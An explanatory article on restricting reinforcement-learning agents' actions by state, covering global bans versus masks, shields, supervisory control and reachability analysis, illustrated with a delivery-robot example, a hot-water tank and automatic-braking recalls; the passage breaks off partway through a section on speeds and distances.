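# Restricting a reinforcement learning agent's actions by state: blocking an action where it is dangerous and keeping it where it is needed

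## Background: how a learning agent chooses actions and how actions are forbidden

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. In the Princeton doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) describes the central idea as specifying "what the agent should want, rather than prescribing exactly how it should behave". A reward function assigns a number to the consequences of each action, and the agent looks for the behaviour that earns the most total reward.

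An agent that learns for itself how to earn reward may learn behavior that breaks a machine or injures a bystander, so engineers often want to forbid some of its actions. But the same action can wreck the agent in one situation and be its only means of escape in another.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write it as a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ):

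- S is the set of states. A state consists of the facts about the situation that determine, together with the action, what can happen next.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one.

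"Markov" means that once the current state is known, the earlier history doesn't help predict what happens next. This is a demanding condition, and what an agent observes may not meet it. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) gives the example of an agent in a maze whose camera shows a door. Many places in the maze may look like that, and each may call for a different action. A restriction that varies by state has the same problem, because applying it requires telling the states apart. The basic theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent sees the true state.

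For example, a small delivery robot has four actions (wait, slow, fast and turn). Each cell of the table gives the next state and the reward.

| State | wait | slow | fast | turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | Ledge, 0 | Crossing, 0 | Failure, 12 | Ramp, 0 |
| Crossing | Failure, 0 | Failure, 0 | Goal, 10 | Failure, 0 |
| Ramp | Failure, 0 | Failure, 0 | Failure, 0 | Failure, 0 |

The run ends at Goal or Failure, and the discount factor is 0.9. Moves are deterministic, so each P(s′ | s, a) is either 0 or 1. At the Ledge, going fast earns the 12 for delivering the parcel early but wrecks the robot. At the Crossing, a train is coming, and only going fast gets the robot clear of the rails. On the Ramp, all four actions wreck the robot.

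The fast action is therefore fatal at the Ledge but the only safe action at the Crossing. The rewards don't reflect this, since the largest reward in the table is for taking an action in a state where it destroys the robot.

### Policies, returns and action values

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action for each state, or the probability of each action. To compare two policies one has to score whole runs, and the score is the return, the sum of the rewards from time t onwards with later ones discounted:

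$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value. Discounting by γ is equivalent to assuming that the run has a chance of 1 − γ, or one in ten for the robot, of ending at each step.

The action value is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_0 \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

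Going slow at the Ledge earns no reward itself, so its action value depends entirely on which action the policy picks next, at the Crossing. One action there earns 10, and the other three wreck the robot.

For the best possible policy, the action values satisfy a recursive condition, Bellman's equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

In words, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An agent that knew Q* could pick the action with the highest value in each state. But the maximum in the formula runs over every action, including those a safety engineer would never allow. Under a safety requirement, "optimal" has to mean the best return among the policies that meet it, which can be lower than the best return without the requirement.

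### How the agent learns

If the designer knows P and r and the states are few, a computer can solve Bellman's equation directly. Usually the designer does not know them, and the agent has to estimate action values from experience. The best-known method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate for each pair of state and action. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, collects reward r and lands in s′, it corrects the estimate by a fraction η of the error:

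$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

If the outcome was better than the estimate, the estimate rises, and the agent becomes more likely to choose that action next time. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters, typically the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises the expected return, so that actions with good consequences become more likely.

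Either way the agent has to explore, because an agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate may never find out about the others. A common method, ε-greedy, takes the highest-rated action most of the time and a random one with probability ε. With ε at 0.1 and four actions, each action has at least a 1 in 40 chance of being chosen on every visit to a state. The robot would therefore go fast on about 1 in 40 visits to the Ledge even if that action had the lowest estimate. However much experience the robot gains, this rate falls only if ε is reduced.

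A designer could attach a heavy penalty to Failure and let the agent learn to avoid it. The agent must then incur the penalty before it can learn from it, which means wrecking robots, and it keeps exploring afterwards. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents in a grid world where the agent can slip into lava. The unrestricted agent reached a reasonable reward but kept committing safety violations throughout training. Agents whose risky moves were blocked earned high reward early and committed few violations. A small grid is very different from a warehouse or a road, but this result is enough to show that an agent can earn a good reward while behaving unsafely.

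### Forbidding actions

A failure state is a state that the designer has declared the agent must never reach. This rule is separate from the reward, and in the robot's table Failure carries no penalty. Kushwaha and colleagues classify such requirements, which must hold at every time step, as stricter than limits on a long-run average. A designer can encode them by sending every violation to an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave.

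Rules about timing can also be expressed as failure states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a rule that a valve, whenever it opens, must stay open for at least three seconds. The valve's position alone doesn't show whether the rule has been broken. But if the state includes the time since the valve opened, the designer can declare "closed after two seconds" a failure.

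A global ban removes an action in every state, while a state-dependent restriction forbids it in some states and allows it in others. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a function ∇ that assigns to each state s the set ∇(s) of actions the agent may take there. A global ban is the special case in which the same action is missing from every set.

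Even for the robot, restricting actions by state gives a designer many more restrictions to choose from. Four actions have 15 non-empty subsets, so a designer who allows the same actions in every state has 15 options, including the one that forbids nothing. A designer who can choose a separate subset for the Ledge, the Crossing and the Ramp has 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375. But someone then has to work out which actions to forbid in each state.

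Striking only the cells that lead directly to Failure may not be enough. The Ramp is a dead end, a state that is not itself a failure state but from which no policy can avoid failure. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet. Whoever designs the restriction therefore has to reason backwards from the failure states.

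The literature often uses four terms for ways to impose a restriction. An action mask sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero before the agent chooses. A safety filter checks each action the agent proposes and changes any that is unsafe in the current state. A shield is a safety filter that engineers compute from a finite model of the environment and a formal safety requirement. A cost constraint assigns a number, called a cost, to each unwanted event and keeps the expected total under a limit, which turns the problem into a constrained Markov decision process.

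The terms "shield" and "mask" overlap. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has two versions: one gives the agent a list of safe actions before it decides, and the other corrects the decision afterwards. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* computes a shield and gives it to the agent as a mask, a row of yes-or-no entries at every step. "Shield" therefore refers to the source of the restriction, and "mask" refers to the form in which the agent receives it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "shield" more broadly, to include limits on the probabilities with which an agent may mix its actions.

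Definitions of a safety filter agree more closely. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which applies filters to driver assistance in motor racing, has the filter intervene only when the proposed action would compromise future safety. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides the filter into parts, including a monitor that computes a safety margin and a safe policy that supplies the replacement action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, adds that, in practice, the filter needs up-to-date estimates of the state and a fallback for when its own calculation fails.

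Unlike the other methods, a cost constraint applies to the policy as a whole and doesn't rule out any particular state-action pair. It limits the expected total cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still fail occasionally.

### Hard braking on the road

In road traffic, the equivalent of the robot's "fast" action is hard braking, which often prevents a crash when there is an obstacle ahead. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, finalised a standard in 2024 that requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. The system detects an imminent collision with a vehicle or pedestrian in front and applies the brakes if the driver has not. The agency projected that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

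The same hard braking can cause a crash when nothing is in the way and a vehicle is closing in from behind. The robotaxi company Zoox reported two such collisions to the regulator in April 2024. In Las Vegas, one of its test vehicles braked harder than necessary for a cyclist alongside, and a motorcycle that was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up fast behind another test vehicle. The vehicle's software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle.

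NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injury. The recall covered 258 units of the driving system. NHTSA's recall acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), lists a motorcyclist rapidly approaching from behind as one of the triggering scenarios. Zoox had argued that the problem was not a defect because such situations were rare and the harm slight, but it still filed the recall after updating the software.

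The pattern comes from the traffic, so it holds whether or not the driving software learned its policy by reinforcement. A ban on hard braking would have prevented the rear-end collisions but brought back the frontal ones. A rule based on the road both ahead and behind can do better, but not always. With a child in front and a lorry close behind, every available action may carry some risk, and classifying actions as safe or unsafe is no longer enough to choose between them.

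Regulators are still working out when automatic braking is needed and when it is dangerous. In November 2026, NHTSA's press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency also asked for data on false activations and on the dangers of unexpected braking.

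## Deciding whether an action can be banned everywhere

A global ban is the easiest restriction to write down, so designers tend to consider it first. Whether a global ban is acceptable depends on what the agent loses in the states where it needs the action. The delivery robot example is small enough to calculate that loss by hand.

### What the robot loses

With no restriction, the robot goes fast at the Ledge because that earns 12 at once, while going slow there and then fast at the Crossing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

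If the designer requires that the robot never reach Failure, the robot cannot go fast at the Ledge. It cannot turn either, because the Ramp is a dead end. The best safe policy is to go slow immediately and then fast, for a return of 9, which is 3 less than the robot could get without this requirement. Waiting first is also safe, but each step of delay reduces the return by a tenth.

Suppose the designer bans going fast everywhere. The Crossing becomes a dead end, because the other three actions all leave the robot in front of the train. Going slow at the Ledge then becomes unsafe too, even though it isn't banned, because it leads to the Crossing. To stay safe, the robot has to wait at the Ledge forever, which gives a return of 0.

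Dead ends spread backward along the route until they reach a state that has another safe action. In the example, the spread stops at the Ledge because the robot can wait there. If the ledge were crumbling and waiting were fatal, the Ledge would also become a dead end, and the designer would have to check the state before it. The next section gives the general procedure for this backward computation. A robot that is already at the Crossing when the ban takes effect has no safe action left.

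Banning an action everywhere can stop the agent from doing its task even if it rarely needs that action. Suppose that going slow at the Ledge led to an open path 99 times in 100 and to the Crossing only once. If failure must never happen, the ban on going fast still makes going slow at the Ledge unsafe, so the robot has to give up the delivery. A designer who only counted how often the robot needs to go fast would badly underestimate the ban's effect.

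Banning fast removes the reward for one kind of wreck, but it also leaves every policy in the example earning exactly 0, including the ones that drive down the Ramp. An agent that learns only from rewards therefore can't learn to prefer waiting to the other kinds of wreck.

### Pricing the action and pricing the failure

A softer alternative to a ban is to charge the robot a price c each time it goes fast. The two ways of earning a reward from the Ledge are then worth

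$$\text{fast at the Ledge: } 12 - c \qquad\qquad \text{slow, then fast: } 0.9\,(10 - c) = 9 - 0.9c$$

The robot chooses the safe delivery only if the second amount exceeds both the first, which requires a penalty above 30, and the 0 from waiting, which requires a penalty below 10. No penalty meets both conditions. At the Ledge, the robot still goes fast at penalties up to 12, and above 12 its best option is to earn 0, which it can do by waiting. At the Crossing, any penalty above 10 makes the robot let the train hit it, because that earns 0 and escaping earns less than 0.

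The same arithmetic applies when training language models to call tools. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) considers a model that answers questions about a video and can zoom in, recall earlier footage or wait for more. If the best tool's gain in accuracy is too small relative to the penalty for using a tool, answering directly has a higher expected reward than using any tool. *Translate-R1* (2026), which trains a model to decide when to call a translation tool, points out that a flat penalty discourages tool use equally for languages that need the tool and those that don't. It instead applies the penalty only where the model has already given enough correct answers without the tool.

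For the robot, the remedy is to penalize the failure instead of the action. If each move into Failure carries a penalty of p, going fast at the Ledge is worth 12 − p and the safe route is still worth 9, so any penalty above 3 gives the right behaviour. The penalty works back through Bellman's equation and lowers the value only of those uses of the action that lead to failure, so the designer doesn't have to know which uses those are. Penalizing the action itself would lower the value of every use, including the rescue.

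This works well beyond the example. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that for a deterministic system there is always a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe and earns as much as the best safe policy. Larger penalties do no harm. The proof assumes that a run that has entered a dead end fails within some maximum number of steps, T. A sufficient penalty is then anything above

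$$p^* = \left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{r_{\text{out}} - r_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}$$

Here R_U is the largest reward available once failure is unavoidable, r_out is the largest reward for any action that leads to a dead end or a failure, and r_in is the smallest reward for an action that keeps failure avoidable. V_min is the best safe policy's lowest value in any state where failure is still avoidable.

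The formula gives a higher penalty than necessary. Massiani and colleagues charge the penalty on arrival in the failure state, one discounted step later than above, which raises the robot's true threshold from 3 to about 3.3, but the formula gives 14.8. The factor at the end of the formula also grows quickly when failure is slow to arrive, because an agent that discounts heavily gives little weight to a distant crash unless the penalty is very large. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 50 steps between the dead end and the crash, the factor is about 194.

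The theorem describes optimal policies, and a training run may not find one. As Massiani and colleagues note, a very large penalty can make the agent explore poorly. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trained agents with only partial observations to reach a goal among pillars. Raising the collision penalty 25-fold and 50-fold, with ten training runs at each level, did not produce as much clearance as adding a reward term that pushed the agents away from the pillars. A still larger penalty might have worked, or it might have outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

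Some algorithms also reward the agent for keeping its choices random. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that a large enough penalty brings the policies they learn within any chosen tolerance of safety, provided the tolerance is greater than zero.

A designer who knows where the action is wrong can instead penalise it only in those states. A penalty of more than 3 for going fast at the Ledge, with none at the Crossing, also gives the safe delivery. Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents this way in *RLVP*. A rule engine checked the state before each action and penalised actions such as a destructive command or a phone call made before its preconditions were met.

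On a benchmark of real shell tasks, the penalty cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode over five training runs. Task success was about the same, at 10 per cent with the penalty and 12 per cent without it, but both rates were so low that the test could hardly have detected a loss of ability. The penalised agents remained active, taking about 13 productive actions per episode, against 4 without the penalty. But when Li and Shi removed the reward for success in a separate experiment and left only the penalty, task success fell to zero in every run. Doing nothing was the best way to avoid penalties, just as waiting is best for the robot when the penalty for going fast is more than 12.

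### When a ban costs nothing

The example suggests an exact test. Call the action b and the starting state s₀. Let V_safe be the best return from s₀ among safe policies, and V_ban the best return among safe policies that never use b. Then

$$V_{\text{ban}}(s_0) = V_{\text{safe}}(s_0) \iff \text{some optimal safe policy from } s_0 \text{ never uses } b$$

If some optimal safe policy never uses b, it is still available under the ban. Removing options can't produce a better policy, so the best achievable value is still V_safe. Conversely, if the best achievable value under the ban is V_safe, the best remaining policy is safe and earns V_safe without using b, so it is an optimal safe policy of the kind required.

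From the Ledge, the best safe policy uses only slow and fast, so the designer can ban wait, turn, or both without loss. Banning either slow or fast makes the best remaining safe policy worse by 9. These results depend on the starting state. If every run began at the Crossing, the designer could also ban slow without loss.

Whether an action can be banned everywhere also depends on what else the designer has banned. A ban on wait is harmless by itself, and a ban on fast alone leaves the robot waiting safely at the Ledge. If both are banned, the robot has to leave the Ledge, and every way of leaving ends in a wreck. It is therefore not enough for each action to pass the test separately, because a new ban can make an earlier one harmful.

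Duplicates are the clearest case for a ban. If two actions have the same reward and the same effects in every state, the designer can remove either, though not both. For near-duplicates, Zhong, Yang and Zhao (2024), in *No Prior Mask*, proved a bound on the loss. They measure the difference between two actions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-state distributions, which is zero when the distributions are identical. If the divergence stays below ε within a group of actions, replacing the group with one of its members changes the policy's value by at most

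$$\frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where r_max is the largest reward. This is reassuring only for actions that are almost identical. With a discount factor of 0.9, a largest reward of 12 and ε at 0.05, the low end of the range that Zhong and colleagues recommend, the bound is about 340. No policy in such a problem can earn more than 120.

An action is also safe to ban if it is dominated, meaning that in every state the agent may reach, some other safe action is at least as good. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) gives a test for a single state that works even when the designer doesn't know the exact transition probabilities. The paper proves that no optimal policy takes an action whose best-case return is below what the agent can guarantee itself from that state in the worst case. This justifies a global ban only if the action's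 best-case return is below that guarantee in every state the agent may reach.

The designer has to remove the unsafe actions, or include the penalty for failure in the rewards, before looking for dominated actions. With the robot's raw rewards, going slow at the Ledge is worth 9 and going fast is worth 12, so the test would discard going slow, the only safe way to make the delivery.

Measures of whether an action has any effect need similar care. Ardon, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Inapplicable Actions Learning for Knowledge Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, define an action as inapplicable in a state if it leaves the environment essentially unchanged, and mask it there. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation*, filter out actions that have little influence on the next state. Both methods aim to speed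 up learning. Waiting at the Ledge is inapplicable by Ardon and colleagues' definition, since the robot stays where it is, but when the fast action is banned, waiting is the only action that keeps the robot undamaged.

When an action passes the test, banning it everywhere has several advantages. The ban doesn't depend on sensor readings, so it can't fail because the agent mistakes one state for another. An auditor can confirm the ban by reading the list of commands, whereas auditing a state-dependent rule requires going through the states. The agent also has fewer actions to try, which often speeds up learning.

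### Experiments on removing actions

Much of the early evidence on learning speed came from video games. Entrants in Minecraft-based competitions routinely removed "sneak" and "backward" from their agents' controls, mostly on intuition. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) tested this practice by training agents with larger and smaller action sets and comparing their scores.

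The effect of removing actions varied by game. In Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional platform game, every agent that could move backward learned more slowly, presumably because random exploration kept undoing the agent's progress. In six Atari games, cutting the 18 joystick actions down to the ones each game needs made no clear difference on average. In the shooter Doom, agents with fewer movement buttons did worse in the harder scenarios.

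The same study tested a state-dependent mask and global removal in four small tasks from the strategy game StarCraft II. The mask blocked actions that were unavailable at that moment, and a further version also removed every action the task never required. In the task of building as many marines as possible, agents could not learn without the mask, and adding global removal raised their final score considerably. In the two simplest tasks, neither made a difference. Kanervisto and colleagues advise starting with only the necessary actions and adding others back once the agent can learn. This is sensible for a game, where a missing action lowers the score, but it is a risky way to find out which actions a machine might need to avoid a crash.

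*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reports a more recent comparison, with agents trained in one town of the CARLA driving simulator and tested five times on each of 11 routes. The full set had 11 steering values. A fixed set kept the five nearest to straight ahead, and a mask allowed about five values around the current steering position. In a fourth version, the agent chose one of five changes to the current steering. The target in the table is 60 per cent of the best average reward that any version reached in training.

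| Steering choices | Training steps to target | Success, several turns | Success, one turn | Success, straight | Success, full route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 1.88 million | 50% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Fixed set of five | 1.41 million | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Mask around current steering | 2.75 million | 50% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Change to current steering | 1.02 million | 50% | 70% | 100% | 80% |

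The fixed set and the mask offer about the same number of choices at each step, so comparing them is a fair test of removing actions everywhere against removing them by state. Over all 55 test drives, the percentages work out to 35 successes each for the fixed set, the mask and the full set. The agent that chose a change to the steering did best, with 43 successes, and the agent with the mask was the slowest of the four to learn. Two narrower fixed sets, with three steering values each, did so poorly in training that Delavari and colleagues left them out of the road tests. The mask limited how sharply the steering could change and took no account of obstacles, so the experiment is weak evidence about masks designed for safety. It does show that making a restriction depend on the state doesn't guarantee better driving.

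A badly chosen state-dependent restriction can be much worse than a ban. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained an adversary to remove actions from another agent where losing them would hurt it most. In one test, the agent had to cross a five-by-five grid to a goal while a predator tried to intercept it. With all its actions available, it earned an average reward of 0.70. With "up" banned everywhere, it earned 0.71 because it found other routes. When the adversary chose which action to remove in each state, the reward fell to −0.58.

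Kujur estimates the damage from each removal as the probability of reaching the state times the gap in value between the best action and the one the agent is forced to take. The robot is certain to reach the Crossing, where the gap is 10, or 9 after discounting. This equals the value lost by banning fast. The estimate ignores detours, though. If the Ledge also had a safe footbridge worth 7, the same ban would reduce the value by only 2.

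In a small poker game, Kujur also removed one action in each of about 65 situations, choosing the situations at random or with the trained adversary. The agent averaged −1.03 with random choices and −2.32 with the adversary's, although both methods removed the same number of actions.

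## Working out which actions are safe in each state

A designer who has rejected a global ban needs a list of the safe actions in each state, and starts by identifying the failure states. The robot has only one, called Failure. For a car or a chemical plant, the designer has to describe the failure states as conditions, such as a gap of zero to the vehicle ahead or a tank level above the rim. Near misses don't count as failure states, because the calculation will show which of them make failure unavoidable.

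Forbidding every action that leads straight to a failure state still allows some unsafe actions. At the Ledge, this rule removes "fast" but keeps "turn", which leads to the Ramp, a dead end. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes actions like "turn" as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

Looking two steps ahead would be enough to reject the turn action at the Ledge, but any fixed look-ahead will miss dead ends that lead to failure only beyond its limit. Working backward from the failure states avoids having to guess how far to look.

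### Deleting the dead ends

For a model with finitely many states, the procedure has three steps:

1. Start with the set W of all states that are not failure states.
2. Delete from W every state in which no action is certain to lead to a state still in W.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

If F is the set of failure states, this amounts to

$$W_0 = S \setminus F, \qquad W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{for some } a,\ \text{every } s' \text{ with } P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ is in } W_k \,\}$$

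The safe action set of a state then contains every action whose possible next states all lie in the final W.

For the robot, W starts with the Ledge, the Crossing, the Ramp and the Goal. The Goal counts as safe because the run ends there. The first round deletes the Ramp. The Crossing stays in W because going fast leads to the Goal, and the Ledge stays because waiting keeps the robot where it is. The second round deletes nothing, so the procedure stops.

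| State | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ledge | wait, slow | fast (leads to Failure), turn (leads to the Ramp) |
| Crossing | fast | wait, slow, turn (all lead to Failure) |
| Ramp | none | all four |

The procedure checks only whether a move is possible, not how likely it is. If going slow at the Ledge had a one-in-a-million chance of wrecking the robot, the procedure would remove slow from the safe set there. A designer who can accept that chance needs a different calculation, which a later section covers.

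Every round except the last deletes at least one state, so there is at most one more round than there are states. A program can avoid rescanning the whole model each round. When it deletes a state, it looks up the moves that lead there, removes those actions, and then deletes any state left with no actions. It handles each move only once, so the work grows linearly with the size of the model. *Reactive Supervisory Control of Open Discrete-event Systems* (2018) gives the same linear bound for models in which an opponent also makes moves.

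### Why there is a single most permissive answer

Every state in the final W has an action that is certain to keep the agent in W, and W contains no failure states. An agent that starts in W can therefore avoid failure forever.

From a state deleted in round k, every policy has some chance of failing within k steps. In a state deleted in the first round, every action has some chance of causing failure at the next step. In a state deleted in the second round, every action has some chance of leading to failure or to a state deleted in the first round. The same reasoning applies to later rounds.

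The safe action sets are therefore the most permissive restriction that guarantees safety. Allowing one more action in any state of W would let the agent reach a dead end or a failure state. An agent restricted to exactly these sets can still achieve the highest return of any safe policy, as the next section explains.

Combining restrictions also shows why the answer is unique. Suppose one engineer's rule allows only waiting at the Ledge, and another's allows only going slow there and then fast at the Crossing. Both rules are safe. A combined rule can allow an action in a state whenever either engineer's rule allows it and is safe from that state. Every move then leads to a state from which at least one of the two rules is safe, so the combined rule is safe too. Combining all the safe rules this way gives the largest safe rule.

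This argument doesn't work for every kind of requirement. Suppose the robot must never fail and must also deliver the parcel eventually. A rule that makes the robot leave the Ledge after at most ten waits meets this requirement, and so does a rule with any other limit. But a rule that allows everything these rules allow would let the robot wait forever, so there is no most permissive rule and the designer has to pick a limit. If the robot had to deliver the parcel within 20 steps, there would be a single most permissive rule again, because the designer can count a missed deadline as a failure state.

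### Supervisors that can only say no

Control engineers developed this idea in the 1980s under the name supervisory control. According to *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), computer scientists dismissed it as trivial, while control specialists thought it impractical. One journal reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and only the third journal to consider the main paper accepted it.

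Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), describe a factory or a computer network as a sequence of events, such as a part arriving or a machine breaking down. A supervisor can disable some events but not others, such as breakdowns. It never chooses what happens next, so another controller or a learning agent can make that choice.

Let L be the set of event sequences that the system can produce, K the set that the designer wants to allow, and Σ_u the set of events that the supervisor cannot disable. Write K̄ for the set of all beginnings of sequences in K. A supervisor can enforce the designer's wishes only if

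$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}$$

In words, if an acceptable sequence is followed by an event that the supervisor cannot stop, the result must still be acceptable. Ramadge and Wonham show that when K fails this test, it still contains a unique largest subset that passes. Their algorithm finds this subset by repeated deletion. If the model of the system has m states and the model of the requirement has n, the algorithm needs at most mn rounds.

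Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is one-way and admits only one of the animals, and the supervisor can shut any door except one. The cat and the mouse must never be in the same room, and they must always be able to return to where they started. In the solution, either animal may leave its room first. If the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in its room. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse into only those rooms from which it can return. Whether a door should be open therefore depends on where both animals are.

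In *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022) apply the theory to learning agents. In their example, one robot carries items to a buffer that holds one item, and a second robot takes them away. Each robot must deliver an item within five steps of picking it up, and the first robot may put an item down only if the buffer is empty.

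If the first robot picks up an item while the buffer is full and the second robot breaks down before clearing it, the first can be left holding the item past the deadline. The pickup itself breaks none of these rules, just as turning at the Ledge causes no immediate failure. The largest enforceable version of the rules forbids the first robot to pick anything up unless the buffer is empty.

The main obstacle in practice has been the number of states. Wonham and colleagues point out that ten machines with five states each have almost 10 million joint states. Even a procedure whose running time is proportional to the size of the model can be too slow for a model that large.

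### From a written requirement to a shield

Computer scientists were working on a closely related problem called reactive synthesis, in which a computer constructs a program that meets a specification whatever its environment does. Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar (2017) credit Alonzo Church with posing the problem in 1957, and Büchi and Landweber with the first solutions in 1969. The two fields developed largely separately until Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2017) set out a formal connection between them in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*. In the same year, Ehlers also worked with Alshiekh and colleagues to bring reactive synthesis to learning agents, in the form of the shield.

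One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to learn which water levels use the least energy. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open and zero when it is closed. The outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

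The designer writes these requirements in linear temporal logic, where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step":

$$G(\text{level} > 0) \wedge G(\text{level} < 100) \wedge G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big)$$

A fourth clause, with "open" and "close" exchanged, covers opening the valve. The computer then builds the shield in four stages:

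1. It translates the formula into an automaton, a simple machine with a finite memory. The automaton reads the water level and the valve setting each second and enters an error state if they break a rule. Its memory records how recently the valve switched.
2. It combines this automaton with a second one that describes the tank. The second automaton can be coarse, but it must include everything the real tank might do.
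3. It treats the combination as a game. Each second, the environment picks any water level that the flow limits allow, and the system responds with a valve setting. The system wins if it never reaches the error state. The game for the tank has 602 states.
4. It runs the backward procedure on the game. A state survives if the system has a response to every possible move of the environment that keeps the game among the surviving states. The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to a surviving state.

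The resulting shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds and can let in 6 litres, so a tank at 94 litres could reach the 100-litre limit. A shield that checked only the next second would allow the valve to open at 97 litres. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again. The designer did not have to specify either threshold, because both follow from the flow limits and the three-second rule.

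Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, given the model. For every action it blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the model and the observations so far, in which the action would create a risk that no later choice could remove. The action may still be safe in the real environment. For example, if the outflow from the tank never fell below half a litre per second, opening the valve at 94 litres would be safe, but the shield would still block it.

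If the model leaves out something that can happen, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, an inflow of 3 litres per second could take a tank from 93 litres to 102 in three seconds. In the game, any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the system, so the calculation doesn't protect against it.

Building the shields took less than a second for the tank and two seconds each for a nine-by-nine grid world and a simulated car. The models were small. For example, the only input to the car's shield was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.

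Finer models quickly become slow to analyse. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) note that the computation needed to build a complete shield in advance grows exponentially with the number of state and action dimensions, while coarse models can block too much. They instead analyse only the states that the agent could reach soon, while it is on its way to its next decision. A service robot going down a corridor, for example, has until the end of the corridor to work out which turnings are safe.

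This saves a lot of computation, but the fixed look-ahead can again let the agent enter a dead end. Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking further ahead than the distance between neighbouring decision points, and using the method only where the agent can do something else, such as wait, if the analysis isn't finished in time. The delivery robot could wait at the Ledge, but if it waited at the Crossing, the train would hit it.

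### Speeds and distances

A car's speed and position vary continuously, so a computer can't go through all its states one by one. Reachability analysis replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a state is safe with a number. Let g(s) be a safety margin that is negative in failure states and zero or positive everywhere else. The value function V satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\ \max_a V(s') \,\Big\}$$

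where s′ is the state that follows s under action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The state is safe if V(s) is at least zero, and an action is safe if it leads to such a state. The computation starts with V equal to g and applies the formula until the values stop changing, which is the backward procedure with margins in place of deletions. If an action can have several outcomes, the formula uses the worst one.

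Consider a car heading for a stationary obstacle, with brakes that can slow it by 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes v²/10 metres, or 40 metres from 20 m/s and 10 metres from 10 m/s. If the margin g is the gap d to the obstacle, braking fully at once gives the largest possible minimum, so

$$V(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{10}$$

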